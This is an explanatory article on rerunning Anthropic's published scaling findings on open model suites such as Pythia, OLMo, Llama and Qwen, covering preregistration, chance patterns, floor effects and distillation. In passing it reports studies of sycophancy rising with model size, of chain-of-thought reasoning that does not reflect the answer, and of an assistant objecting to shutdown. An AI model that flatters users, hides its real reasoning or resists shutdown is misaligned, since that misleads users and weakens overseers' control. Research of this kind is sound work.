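# Rerunning safety findings from closed model series on open model suites

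## The closed model series and the findings drawn from them

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and developers often build one design at several sizes. In 2022 and 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published safety findings about how such models change as they grow, including whether larger ones flatter their users more or judge their own answers better. The companies did not release the models' weights, which are the trained values of the parameters, so outsiders who want to check a finding must rerun the test on different models. They usually use an open model suite, a family of models in several sizes whose weights anyone can download. Common choices are Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, Llama from Meta, and OLMo and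 Tülu from the Allen Institute for AI. Anthropic's papers are the main candidates for such reruns because the company measured many behaviours across a range of model sizes.

### What a model series is

A closed model series is a set of models of increasing size that one developer trains with the same recipe, uses in its papers and does not release. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an early series from Anthropic, with seven models of 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Anthropic trained each one on 400 billion tokens from the same mixture, mostly filtered web pages and internet books, with about 10% Python code. The models also have the same vocabulary, context length and ratio of width to depth.

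This sameness lets researchers make claims about scale. If the 52-billion-parameter model scores differently from the 810-million-parameter one, size is the obvious explanation, because the developer changed little else. Comparing a small model from Meta with a large one from Google would not support that inference, since they also differ in training text, length of training and later tuning. Within a series, researchers can plot scores against model size to see how they change.

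Behavior may change with model size in any pattern, including a threshold. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, reported that models began to produce less biased answers on request at 22 billion parameters. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that threshold in its title, so outside researchers have already challenged at least one size claim from a closed series.

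Inverse scaling occurs when a desired property gets worse as models get larger. It is more troubling than an ordinary defect because the usual remedy for a weak model is a larger one. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) lists it among the risk factors for alignment failures in future, more capable models. Whether it appears can depend heavily on how researchers pose the question. On a benchmark of social stereotypes, Anthropic's larger models gave more biased answers to the question alone, but the trend reversed when Ganguli and colleagues added a sentence asking for an unbiased answer. Similarly, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) saw no inverse scaling on TruthfulQA, a test that plays on common misconceptions, when the model could read the lettered answer options before choosing. A rerun that changes the wording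 of a test may therefore change the direction of its result.

### From base model to assistant

Training starts with a base model, which learns only to predict the next token. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Turning it into an assistant takes further training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the most direct way. People write example instructions with good responses, and the model learns to imitate them by training on them much as it trained on web pages. Askell and colleagues thought training on preferences was more promising, as preferences also carry information about what a model should avoid.

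Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out Anthropic's version. Crowdworkers chat with a model that offers two responses at each turn, and they pick the more helpful and honest one. In separate sessions they try to provoke bad behaviour and pick the more harmful response. A second model, the reward model (Anthropic's term is "preference model"), then trains on these pairs to give the better response a higher score. The difference between two scores translates into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

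P(A > B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%.

In the last step the assistant writes responses to a large stock of prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its parameters to raise the score. A penalty holds it near its starting point:

total reward = r − λ · D_KL

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's output probabilities have moved from those of the initial model. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001, so low that they suspected the penalty might be unnecessary.

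The reward model learns the preferences of the particular people who supply its comparisons. At one stage, about 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's comparisons, and the company's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The crowdworkers' instructions also matter. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, reports that assistants trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons are significantly more harmless than those trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Calling the original "an RLHF model" therefore doesn't fully specify what a rerun has to match.

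Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses the same kind of preference pairs as RLHF but no separate reward model. It trains the assistant directly to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. Anthropic trained its closed series with RLHF, but many open assistants were trained with DPO. A researcher who reruns an RLHF finding on one of those assistants therefore changes both the model and the training method.

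The SFT stage is a further mismatch. The common open recipe applies SFT to a base model, then RLHF or DPO. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 assistant, also went through SFT before RLHF. Bai and colleagues used context distillation instead, and they name the lack of a supervised stage as a difference from OpenAI's work. Askell and colleagues had written a 4,600-word prompt of 14 fictional conversations with a well-behaved assistant, and found that a base model behaved better when given it. Context distillation trains the model to produce the same output probabilities without the prompt as it does with it. The resulting model is closer to a base model that always has the prompt than to a model trained with SFT.

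RLHF also weakens the argument from sameness. Almost all of Anthropic's comparisons in 2022 came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model had seen little text of the kind that a small model writes. Training the smaller assistants was also less stable. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF helps large models and hurts small ones on standard tests, but they note that the feedback may have suited the large models better. Ganguli and colleagues used the same human feedback for every size, and they saved each model at 50 steps of RLHF and then at every hundredth step up to 1,000, which lets them separate the effect of size from the effect of more training. But they used only one training run at each size, so they can't tell how much of a difference between neighbouring sizes is due to chance.

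### The series behind the main papers

Ganguli and colleagues describe the largest series, which consists of RLHF assistants in eight sizes: 810 million, 1.6 billion, 3.5 billion, 6.4 billion, 13 billion, 22 billion, 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses this series to study whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before answering, and whether that dependence changes with model size.

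Kadavath and colleagues studied self-knowledge in models of 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Nearly all of their results concern base models. Their models have the same architecture and training setup as those of Bai and colleagues, but were trained on 850 billion tokens rather than 400 billion. The "52B" models in the two papers are therefore different, although both are Anthropic models from 2022.

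*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses four base models of about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example carried more or less weight, and the paper relies on these estimates to find the training texts behind particular responses. It credits the four models to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), whose list has no 6.4-billion or 22-billion model. Both sizes appear in the 2023 series of RLHF assistants, so Anthropic probably drew on a larger family of models than the 2022 list shows.

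Size labels are approximate, so a curve's turning point at "13B" should not be read to the nearest billion. Bai and colleagues write "12B" in one place and "13B" in another for what seems to be the same model. Askell and colleagues count only non-embedding parameters, which leaves out the table that converts tokens into numbers. That table holds a large share of a small model's parameters, so an open model whose developer counts every parameter can look bigger than an Anthropic model of the same size.

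### The claims to be rerun

Four of the five claims in the table below come from the papers already named. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published the other, on opinion sycophancy, in 2022. Opinion sycophancy means choosing the answer that matches a view the user has stated on a question without an agreed answer. They used model-written evaluations, which are test sets whose questions language models had generated and filtered. Calibration, in the third row, is how closely the probabilities a model gives match how often it is right.

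| Claim | Original paper | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion sycophancy rises with model size | Perez and colleagues | Base and RLHF |
| Reliance on chain of thought peaks at about 13 billion parameters on most tasks, then falls | Lanham and colleagues | RLHF |
| Larger models are better calibrated and can judge their own answers | Kadavath and colleagues | Almost all base |
| The most influential training texts become more abstract with size | Grosse and colleagues | Base |
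| Gains from RLHF grow with size | Bai and colleagues | Base against RLHF |

Sycophancy shows inverse scaling over the whole range of model sizes. Chain-of-thought faithfulness shows it only above 13 billion parameters, and Lanham and colleagues suspect that their smaller models were not yet capable enough to use written reasoning. Larger models did better on calibration and RLHF. The change in abstraction with size is harder to call good or bad. When the method was used to find the training texts behind a response in which an assistant objects to being shut down, it returned passages that merely shared words with the response for the 810-million-parameter model, and passages about loneliness and survival for the 52-billion-parameter model.

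Lanham and colleagues caution that base models may rely more on the text they have already written, since they are trained only to predict plausible continuations. Testing chain of thought on a suite of base models would therefore do little to confirm or refute the original claim. The influence study has the opposite limitation. Many of its questions came from conversations with an RLHF assistant, but the calculation covers only base models, all of them smaller than the one underlying that assistant. It shows which texts made a base model able to produce a response, but Grosse and colleagues state explicitly that it does not explain why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another.

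Size range also constrains reruns. In the 2022 RLHF experiments, models below about 10 billion parameters did worse on standard tests after RLHF, while the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models did as well or better. Bai and colleagues warn that alignment research confined to small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. The warning applies to reruns because small open models take the least compute to test.

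### What Anthropic released and what it kept

The papers disclose many details of their models and methods. They state model sizes and, for the earlier series, training length and an outline of the data. Lanham and colleagues used eight public multiple-choice benchmarks and printed their prompt. Kadavath and colleagues relied mostly on public tests and showed the question format on which their calibration result depends. Askell and colleagues added their alignment evaluations to BIG-bench, a shared collection of language-model tests, and posted the long assistant prompt online. The influence paper prints its full set of queries and examples of the highest-ranked training texts. Some preference data is also public. By April 2022, Bai and colleagues had released their helpfulness comparisons and promised to release the harmlessness ones.

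Anthropic did not release the weights. Lanham and colleagues thank co-authors for work on "otherwise-unpublished models", and Grosse and colleagues say they used research models distinct from those behind Claude, the company's commercial assistant, so paid access to Claude is no substitute. The pretraining data is also closed, apart from general descriptions of its sources and a limited number of printed excerpts.

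Anthropic also withheld the reward models, and the public comparisons are only part of their training data. Anthropic first trained them on preference data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia, and then on crowdworkers' choices. The 2022 RLHF runs then used 137,000 prompts from the comparison data and another 369,000 written by a large language model.

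## Deciding in advance what would count as reproducing a scaling claim

A rerun on an open suite will rarely match the published curve in every respect, and a replicator who decides afterwards which differences matter can call almost any result a success. The criteria therefore have to be set before the rerun. This takes some care, because a published trend usually combines several claims.

### Splitting a trend into claims that can fail separately

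Lanham and colleagues' chain-of-thought result is a good example. They measured the same-answer rate, or how often a model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought, and read a high rate as low faithfulness. The sign of the trend from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters is positive, because the larger model had a higher rate on seven of eight benchmarks. On six of the eight, the 13-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate of the whole series, so the curve's shape is a V and its turning size is 13 billion.

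In the original paper, these parts did not always occur together. On addition problems, the same-answer rate rose with size throughout, so the sign held but the V's initial fall was missing. Lanham and colleagues also left out their two smallest models on these problems because those models did not reliably return a whole number.

A replicator also has to decide how large a difference must be to count, because the paper's text gives counts of benchmarks and shows the rates only in a plot. With 500 questions per model and rates near 50%, two identical models can easily differ by six percentage points through the choice of questions alone, so noise would pass as a trend under a lower threshold.

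The last part is dependence on RLHF. The chain-of-thought study had no base models for comparison, so it does not show what RLHF contributed. The sycophancy study did, which allows a sharper claim. For a model of size N, the effect of RLHF is

effect(N) = score of the RLHF model − score of the base model

RLHF strengthens the trend only if its effect on sycophancy grows with model size N. If RLHF added ten points of sycophancy at every size, its effect would be large, but the trend would be the same without it.

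Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, ran the same-answer test on open models, and a single verdict would hide part of what they found. Their Pythia models, tuned with DPO on Anthropic's public preference data, reproduced the V shape, but the V turned at 1 billion parameters rather than at the original size. In Llama 2, the rate mostly rose from the smallest size, 7 billion, although on addition problems it was lowest at 13 billion, one of the three sizes tested.

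### Generality and correctness

Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study in which any outcome would be evidence about the earlier claim. They suggest that researchers ask whether a contrary result would lower their confidence in that claim. If it would not, the study only tests how far the claim generalises.

By this standard, most reruns on open suites test whether a finding generalises. Measurements on Llama 2 cannot show that Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model changed its answers more or less often than Lanham and colleagues reported. Bentham and colleagues accept this and assume that the original measurements are valid. They found that small open models favour particular answer letters, but could not check whether Anthropic's small models did the same.

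A failed rerun is also ambiguous because the original may have been a false positive, the rerun may have missed a real effect, or the effect may need conditions that the new models lack. Nosek and Errington give the example of Otto Loewi, whose experiment on frog hearts showed that nerves signal chemically. He and others later failed to repeat it, until researchers realised that he had used winter frogs and that summer frogs respond much more weakly. An open suite may differ from Anthropic's series in some equally important and unnoticed way, such as in its preference data.

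Reruns can still count against a general theory. Suppose someone holds that any sufficiently capable language model stops relying on its written reasoning. Training data and tuning method should then not matter, so a capable open model family that doesn't show the effect is evidence against the theory. The replicator should therefore write down beforehand which differences between models would not matter if the theory were true.

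### What a few sizes can establish

Suppose size has no effect and the scores of n models fall in random order, without ties. Only one of the n! possible orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1) rises from the smallest model to the largest, so the probability of a strictly rising trend is 1/n!.

In a V, the lowest score is between the two ends. Each of the other n−1 scores can go to the left or right of the lowest, and the V then fixes their order on each side. That gives 2^(n−1) arrangements, minus the two in which all the others are on the same side.

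| Number of sizes | Strictly rising | Rising, with at most one pair out of order | V with its lowest point inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 3 |
| 4 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 4 |
| 6 | 1 in 720 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 24 |
| 8 | 1 in 40,320 | 1 in 5,040 | 1 in 320 |

Three model sizes are very weak evidence of a scaling trend. Any order of three scores is a rise, a fall, a V or an inverted V, so a researcher who has not named the pattern beforehand will always find one. If the order is random, the middle size scores lowest one time in three. Using many benchmarks makes a chance success more likely if one success is enough. With eight independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one strictly rising trend is 1 − (5/6)^8, or 77%.

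Requiring strict order across eight sizes is too demanding, since noise can easily swap two neighbours in a real trend. Allowing one pair out of order only slightly raises the probability of seeing the pattern by chance, as the third column shows. These figures are the probability of the pattern if size has no effect, not the probability that a finding is false.

Scaling research often rests on few models. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers and found fits based on as few as four data points among the papers that reported the number. Only 19 of the 51 papers came with analysis code, and only 17 with scores or model checkpoints, so outsiders often cannot check the fits.

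### More questions, more training runs, more families

Adding test questions makes one model's score more precise, but it does not show what a second model trained on the same recipe would have scored. A random seed sets the starting parameters and the order of the data, so two runs of the same recipe can score differently. Most published curves use one run per size.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured this chance variation with ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly stable across runs, but individual answers were not. Agreement between runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, settled at about 0.5. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers with sudden jumps in training loss. A replicator who had downloaded only one of those would have seen a kink in the curve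 and might have attributed it to size.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, reports that the variance between training runs was about twice the variance from sampling test questions. At that ratio, even an infinitely long test would shrink the standard error of one model's score by only 18%.

Chance can also create a turning point. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, reset the last layers of each, and trained them further on the same mixture of news and exam questions. The copies split into two groups. One scored near zero because it never learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. In a separate counting task with small models, average accuracy fell over some ranges of size because a smaller share of runs succeeded, even though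 the average among successful runs kept rising. Both experiments are artificial, but they show why one run per size is weak evidence for a V-shaped trend.

Repeated training runs take a lot of compute, and *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) recommends training models of more sizes instead of training one size with several seeds, since each new size also uses a new seed. This is sensible for estimating a whole curve, but testing a claim that the curve changes direction at a particular size requires repeated runs at that size and its neighbours.

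Testing more families gives evidence about whether a pattern generalizes, and chance is a less plausible explanation for a pattern that appears in all of them. One family of three sizes shows a V by chance one time in three, but three independent families of three sizes all show one by chance only one time in 27.

### Floors and ceilings

A floor effect occurs when models do so badly that a test cannot separate them. Small models often guess on multiple-choice questions or always choose the same letter. Bentham and colleagues tested a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. It gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 100% of the questions, and its accuracy was 23%. A fixed preference for one letter explains this result, which could be mistaken for complete disregard for the reasoning. On TruthfulQA the same model scored 100% without a chain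 of thought, because the version they used always listed the correct answer as A. After they shuffled the options, it scored 26%.

All six Pythia models scored between 23% and 29% on ARC-Easy, while the same-answer rate dropped from 100% at 70 million parameters to 32% at 1.4 billion. The falling side of that V-shaped curve therefore comes entirely from models that cannot do the task. Two other benchmarks in the original study, ARC-Challenge and LogiQA, were also too hard for every model that van der Wal and colleagues tested.

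Ceiling effects arise when accuracy is high. Anthropic's 175-billion-parameter model answered 96% of ARC-Easy questions correctly both with and without a chain of thought. It was wrong on only 4% in each condition, so both answers must be correct, and therefore the same, on at least 92% of questions, whatever role the reasoning played.

The usual precaution is to exclude models at chance and benchmarks near the maximum, under a rule fixed beforehand. However, cutting six model sizes to three raises the probability of a strictly rising trend by luck from 1 in 720 to 1 in 6.

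### Choosing the horizontal axis

Parameter count is the usual measure of scale, but 15 of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed did not explain how they counted parameters or training compute. Two influential studies disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and training data, partly because they differed on whether to include the embedding table in the parameter count.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, Anthropic's two "52B" models from 2022 differ more than twofold in compute, though both sit at the same point on a parameter axis. Whether results are plotted against parameters or compute can therefore move a turning point when comparing model families. The choice hardly matters within Pythia, because every size was trained on the same amount of text and the models stay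 in the same order.

Benchmark accuracy better matches Lanham and colleagues' explanation of the V, which was based on how capable a model was at a task. But accuracy and the same-answer rate are not independent, because high accuracy forces agreement, as the ceiling calculation shows. Part of any slope against accuracy therefore comes from arithmetic alone.

Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is another option. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) notes that models with equal loss tend to perform alike, but it also reports that changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which training corpus looked better. The paper re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. Performance on one commonsense benchmark rose and fell with scale in one set-up and improved smoothly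 in another. Such changes are a reason to expect a trend's shape to carry over less reliably than its sign.

The models in a rerun need to cover a wide enough range on every axis. Lourie and colleagues traced one apparent lack of a trend to models that covered too narrow a range of loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that extrapolation magnifies small sampling errors, so extending a fitted curve beyond the data does not make up for a narrow range. A suite that stops at 3 billion parameters therefore cannot test a claim that a trend changes direction at 13 billion.

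### Pooling families

Putting several families on one plot adds points but loses the control that made a series useful. Suppose one developer's models score 60, 55 and 50 as they grow, and another developer's larger models score 80, 75 and 70. Scores fall with size within each family, yet a line fitted to all six points rises.

In a milder case, Bentham and colleagues found no particular trend in Google's FLAN-T5 models alone. An increase appeared only when they added the larger FLAN-UL2, which Google had pretrained differently. The weak pooled trend across twelve reasoning models in later work on hints is open to the same doubt. It is safer to compute the trend within each family and then count how many families show the same trend.

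### A pre-registration sheet

In *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer describe preregistration as specifying what researchers will do and what they expect to find before they carry out a study. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) adds that researchers post the plan on a public platform with a time stamp and report any departures from it in the final paper.

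Preregistration is a weaker safeguard when the models are already released, because a researcher can try them privately before registering. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the analysis first and running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested 11 prompt and sampling configurations on two tasks where there was no real effect. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. Under this proposal, a scaling rerun needs a whole new model family, which may take a long time to appear. A replicator who cannot wait should at least list every earlier run on the chosen models.

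Recent studies also set strict rules for changes to their plans. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a file of predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and scoring scripts that is never edited, even after a flaw is found. Under the plan in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a recorded deviation makes every claim "descriptive only". For a scaling rerun, it seems enough to downgrade the parts of the claim that the deviation affects. The sheet below draws on the template by Thomas and colleagues and adds the entries that a claim about model size needs.

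| Entry | Fill in before the first run |
|---|---|
| Original claim | Sign, shape, turning size, magnitude and dependence on RLHF, each on its own line; mark any that the chosen models cannot test |
| Models | Family, exact versions, sizes, training method and number of seeds; all earlier runs of this test on them |
| Differences from the original | Which ones the claim treats as irrelevant, and which could excuse a failure |
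| Measurement | Formula for the score, exact prompts, sampling settings, benchmark version, number of questions and order of answer options |
| Invalid answers | What counts as invalid, whether to retry, and the rate at which to drop a model |
| Floor and ceiling | Accuracy limits for excluding a model or benchmark; fewest sizes that must remain |
| Horizontal axis | Parameters (with or without embeddings), compute, loss or accuracy |
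| Pass and fail | For each part of the claim, the pattern and smallest difference required, and how many benchmarks and families must show it |
| Chance | Probability of each passing pattern if the order of sizes were random |
| Meaning of each outcome | What a pass, a failure and a mixed result would each imply about the general claim |
| Deviations | Date, reason and the parts of the claim that become descriptive only |

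## Choosing an open model suite

Few replicators can train their own model series, so a rerun usually depends on models that others have released. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) puts the compute for one set of eight models at 136,070 GPU-hours, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a single 32-billion-parameter model cost about $2.75 million.

A fully open suite includes the weights, training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). An open-weight suite lacks the training data. The weights are enough to run most tests, but not to explain the results. For example, if a large open-weight model flatters users more than a small one, outsiders cannot check whether both were trained on the same text.

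The table lists the main choices, where M and B stand for million and billion parameters. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a math answer is correct.

| Suite | Sizes | Intermediate pretraining checkpoints | Pretraining data | Released post-training stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 154 per model | Public, in exact order | None |
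| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Thousands in all | Public | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | All | Public | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | Yes | Public | SFT, preference training, final |
| Tülu 3 | 8B, 70B, 405B | None | Withheld (Llama 3.1) | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | None | Withheld | Final assistant only |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | None | Withheld | Final assistant only |
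| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | None | Withheld | Final assistant only |
| Qwen3 (dense models) | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | None | Withheld | Final assistant only |

Tülu 3 falls between the two categories. The Allen Institute for AI published the post-training data and recipe for Tülu 3, but started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, whose pretraining text is not public. SmolLM3 comes from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models. Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, which did not release the base model for Qwen3-32B.

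Ettinger and colleagues name three other fully open families: Marin from Stanford, Apertus from a group of Swiss institutions, and K2-V2 from the LLM360 project. Apertus and K2-V2 reach 70 billion parameters, more than Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models. The K2-V2 assistant scored 88.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against 77.1% for the largest OLMo 2 assistant. Fully open models are therefore no longer all weak, but those named here are still far smaller than the largest model in Anthropic's 2023 series, which had 175 billion parameters.

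### How Pythia isolates size

EleutherAI designed Pythia for research on how language models change with training and size, and accepted some loss of performance to keep the models consistent. All eight models trained on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of English text, in the same batches and the same order. Each training step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so by step 50,000 every model has trained on the same 105 billion tokens. Biderman and colleagues saved each model before training, at ten early steps (1, 2, 4, and so on up to 512), and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. They also released a script that rebuilds the contents of any batch, and trained a second set of eight models on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed.

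Pythia's 1.4B and 6.9B models were trained on the same data in the same order, so the data and its order cannot explain a difference in their behavior. The models also have the same tokenizer, batch size and general architecture. Pythia therefore has the same kind of control as Anthropic's early series.

With the checkpoints, a replicator can compare model sizes at equal training compute, which finished models don't allow, as well as at equal data. By the usual formula, training the 12B model to about step 15,000 took as much compute as training the 1.4B model to the end. The match is imperfect because the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) was still high for the 12B model at that point but had fallen to its minimum for the 1.4B model.

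The models also differ in ways besides size. The peak learning rate falls from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the largest. The 1B model has 16 layers, while its neighbours at 410M and 1.4B have 24, so a bump in results at 1B might come from its shape. Pythia Paths, an undated web page about the suite, says the 6.9B and 12B models started from a different initialization because their configuration files omitted a value, but Biderman and colleagues list a single initialization scheme for all sizes. If the web page is right, researchers would need supporting evidence from another model family before attributing a change between 2.8B and 6.9B to size.

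The sizes in the model names also need converting. Pythia's names count the embedding tables, which hold 73% of the parameters in the 70M model, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026). Without them, that model has 19 million parameters and is closest in size to the 13-million-parameter model in Anthropic's early series. The difference is small for the 12B model, which has 11.3 billion parameters without the tables.

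### Where Pythia is too weak

The Pythia models are small and were trained on little text by current standards. OLMo 2's 7B model was trained on 4.05 trillion tokens, more than 13 times as many as Pythia's 6.9B model. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that all eight Pythia sizes scored only slightly above guessing on MMLU. Biderman and colleagues found that the models below 1 billion parameters did poorly on simple addition, even with 16 worked examples in the prompt.

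Easier tasks give usable results for more of the models in a suite. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the Pythia models from 160M to 1.4B all scored at least 92.9% on a simple task, while the 70M model scored between 30% and 67%. The study kept the 70M model as a boundary case and qualified its conclusions wherever that model diverged. A replicator can do the same if most model sizes can do the task.

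The size range is a harder limit, because Pythia ends just below 13 billion parameters, the size at which Lanham and colleagues' curve turned to inverse scaling. The suite also has no official assistant models. EleutherAI warns in the *pythia 160m seed1* model card that these are base models and will not follow instructions as ChatGPT does, although other researchers have since trained preference-tuned versions.

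### Other things that change with size

The developers of newer suites were trying to build good models at each size, and they changed the recipe wherever that helped. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, give the settings for three sizes:

| | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 4.05 trillion | 5.6 trillion | 6.6 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter (approx.) | 580 | 430 | 210 |
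| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |
| Sequences per batch | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Layers | 32 | 40 | 64 |
| Late-stage runs averaged into the final model | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The 32B model also uses a different form of attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from earlier tokens, and it is deeper than the 13B model but no wider. A difference in results between OLMo 2 sizes could come from any of these settings or from the larger models' additional training text. The final weights are averaged from late-stage runs that each used a different random data order, so unlike Pythia's weights, they have no single data order. The differences between OLMo 2 sizes are public, so a replicator can list them on the pre-registration sheet, whereas Meta and Alibaba publish less about how their models differ.

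Distillation is a more serious problem. In distillation, a small model learns to match the output probabilities of a larger one as well as learning from text. Meta made the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2 by pruning, or cutting down, the 8B model of Llama 3.1 and then training them using outputs from the 8B and 70B models. Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 assistants partly on the outputs of larger ones. A small model trained this way may pick up habits, or a level of confidence, that it would not have developed from text alone.

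Suppose a small model would score 50% on a sycophancy test if trained on text without distillation, but distillation from a teacher that scores 80% raises it to 65%. The gap between the two models shrinks from 30 points to 15, even though the underlying effect of size hasn't changed. A flat curve in a distilled family is therefore weak evidence against a scaling claim. A trend that remains after distillation is more informative, since distillation usually brings the scores of different sizes closer together.

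Differences between versions can also be mistaken for effects of size. Llama's 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B models come from two releases and were trained in two different ways. In the OLMo 3 family, the 7B assistant belongs to version 3 and the 32B assistant to version 3.1, which was trained later. EleutherAI retrained the whole Pythia suite and overwrote the first release on 31 March 2023, partly because three sizes had used batches twice as large as the others. It had also renamed the models that January, so the size that early papers call "13B" is now called 12B.

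A model's files can change while its name stays the same. According to Pythia Paths, the download pages for the extra 14M and 31M models held versions trained on the deduplicated Pile until February 2026, when EleutherAI replaced them with versions trained on the standard Pile. If so, the ten-run comparison described earlier mixed a difference in training data with chance variation at those two sizes. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) avoids this problem by recording a snapshot hash, which identifies the exact files, for every model it uses.

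### Base models that have already read assistants

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Web pages collected since then contain many copied conversations with assistants. A base model trained on these pages learns how assistants talk, and it may agree with a user's opinion because the assistants in its training text did. It is still a base model, but it is less comparable to those from 2022.

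Developers now deliberately add instruction data to pretraining. Walsh and colleagues split OLMo 2's pretraining into a long first stage on web text and a short second stage, called midtraining, on selected sources. The midtraining pool includes 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions with answers. For OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues included both instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for later training.

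The OLMo developers released a checkpoint from the end of each training stage, so a replicator can test the model before and after midtraining to see how much midtraining contributed. The earlier checkpoint may still have been trained on assistant conversations from the web, but anyone can search the corpus for them. Neither check is possible with Llama or Qwen. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which EleutherAI assembled in 2020, before assistant conversations were common on the web. In that respect, its models are the closest to what the original papers meant by a base model.

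The tests may also be in the training data. Lanham and colleagues used public benchmarks, and the opinion questions of Perez and colleagues are also public, so a recent model may have been trained on both the questions and the answers. Ettinger and colleagues cite work on open-weight models in which reinforcement learning with spurious rewards improved scores as much as correct rewards did, and they give leaked test questions as an explanation. For their own reinforcement learning experiments, they removed prompts that overlapped with the pretraining and midtraining data.

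### Matching the suite to the test

To test the effect of each training stage, researchers need a saved model from each one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues chose SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B for *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) for this reason, and could then score sycophancy before and after each kind of training. With Llama's and Qwen's official releases, researchers can only compare the base model with the finished assistant, so they cannot separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from that of preference training.

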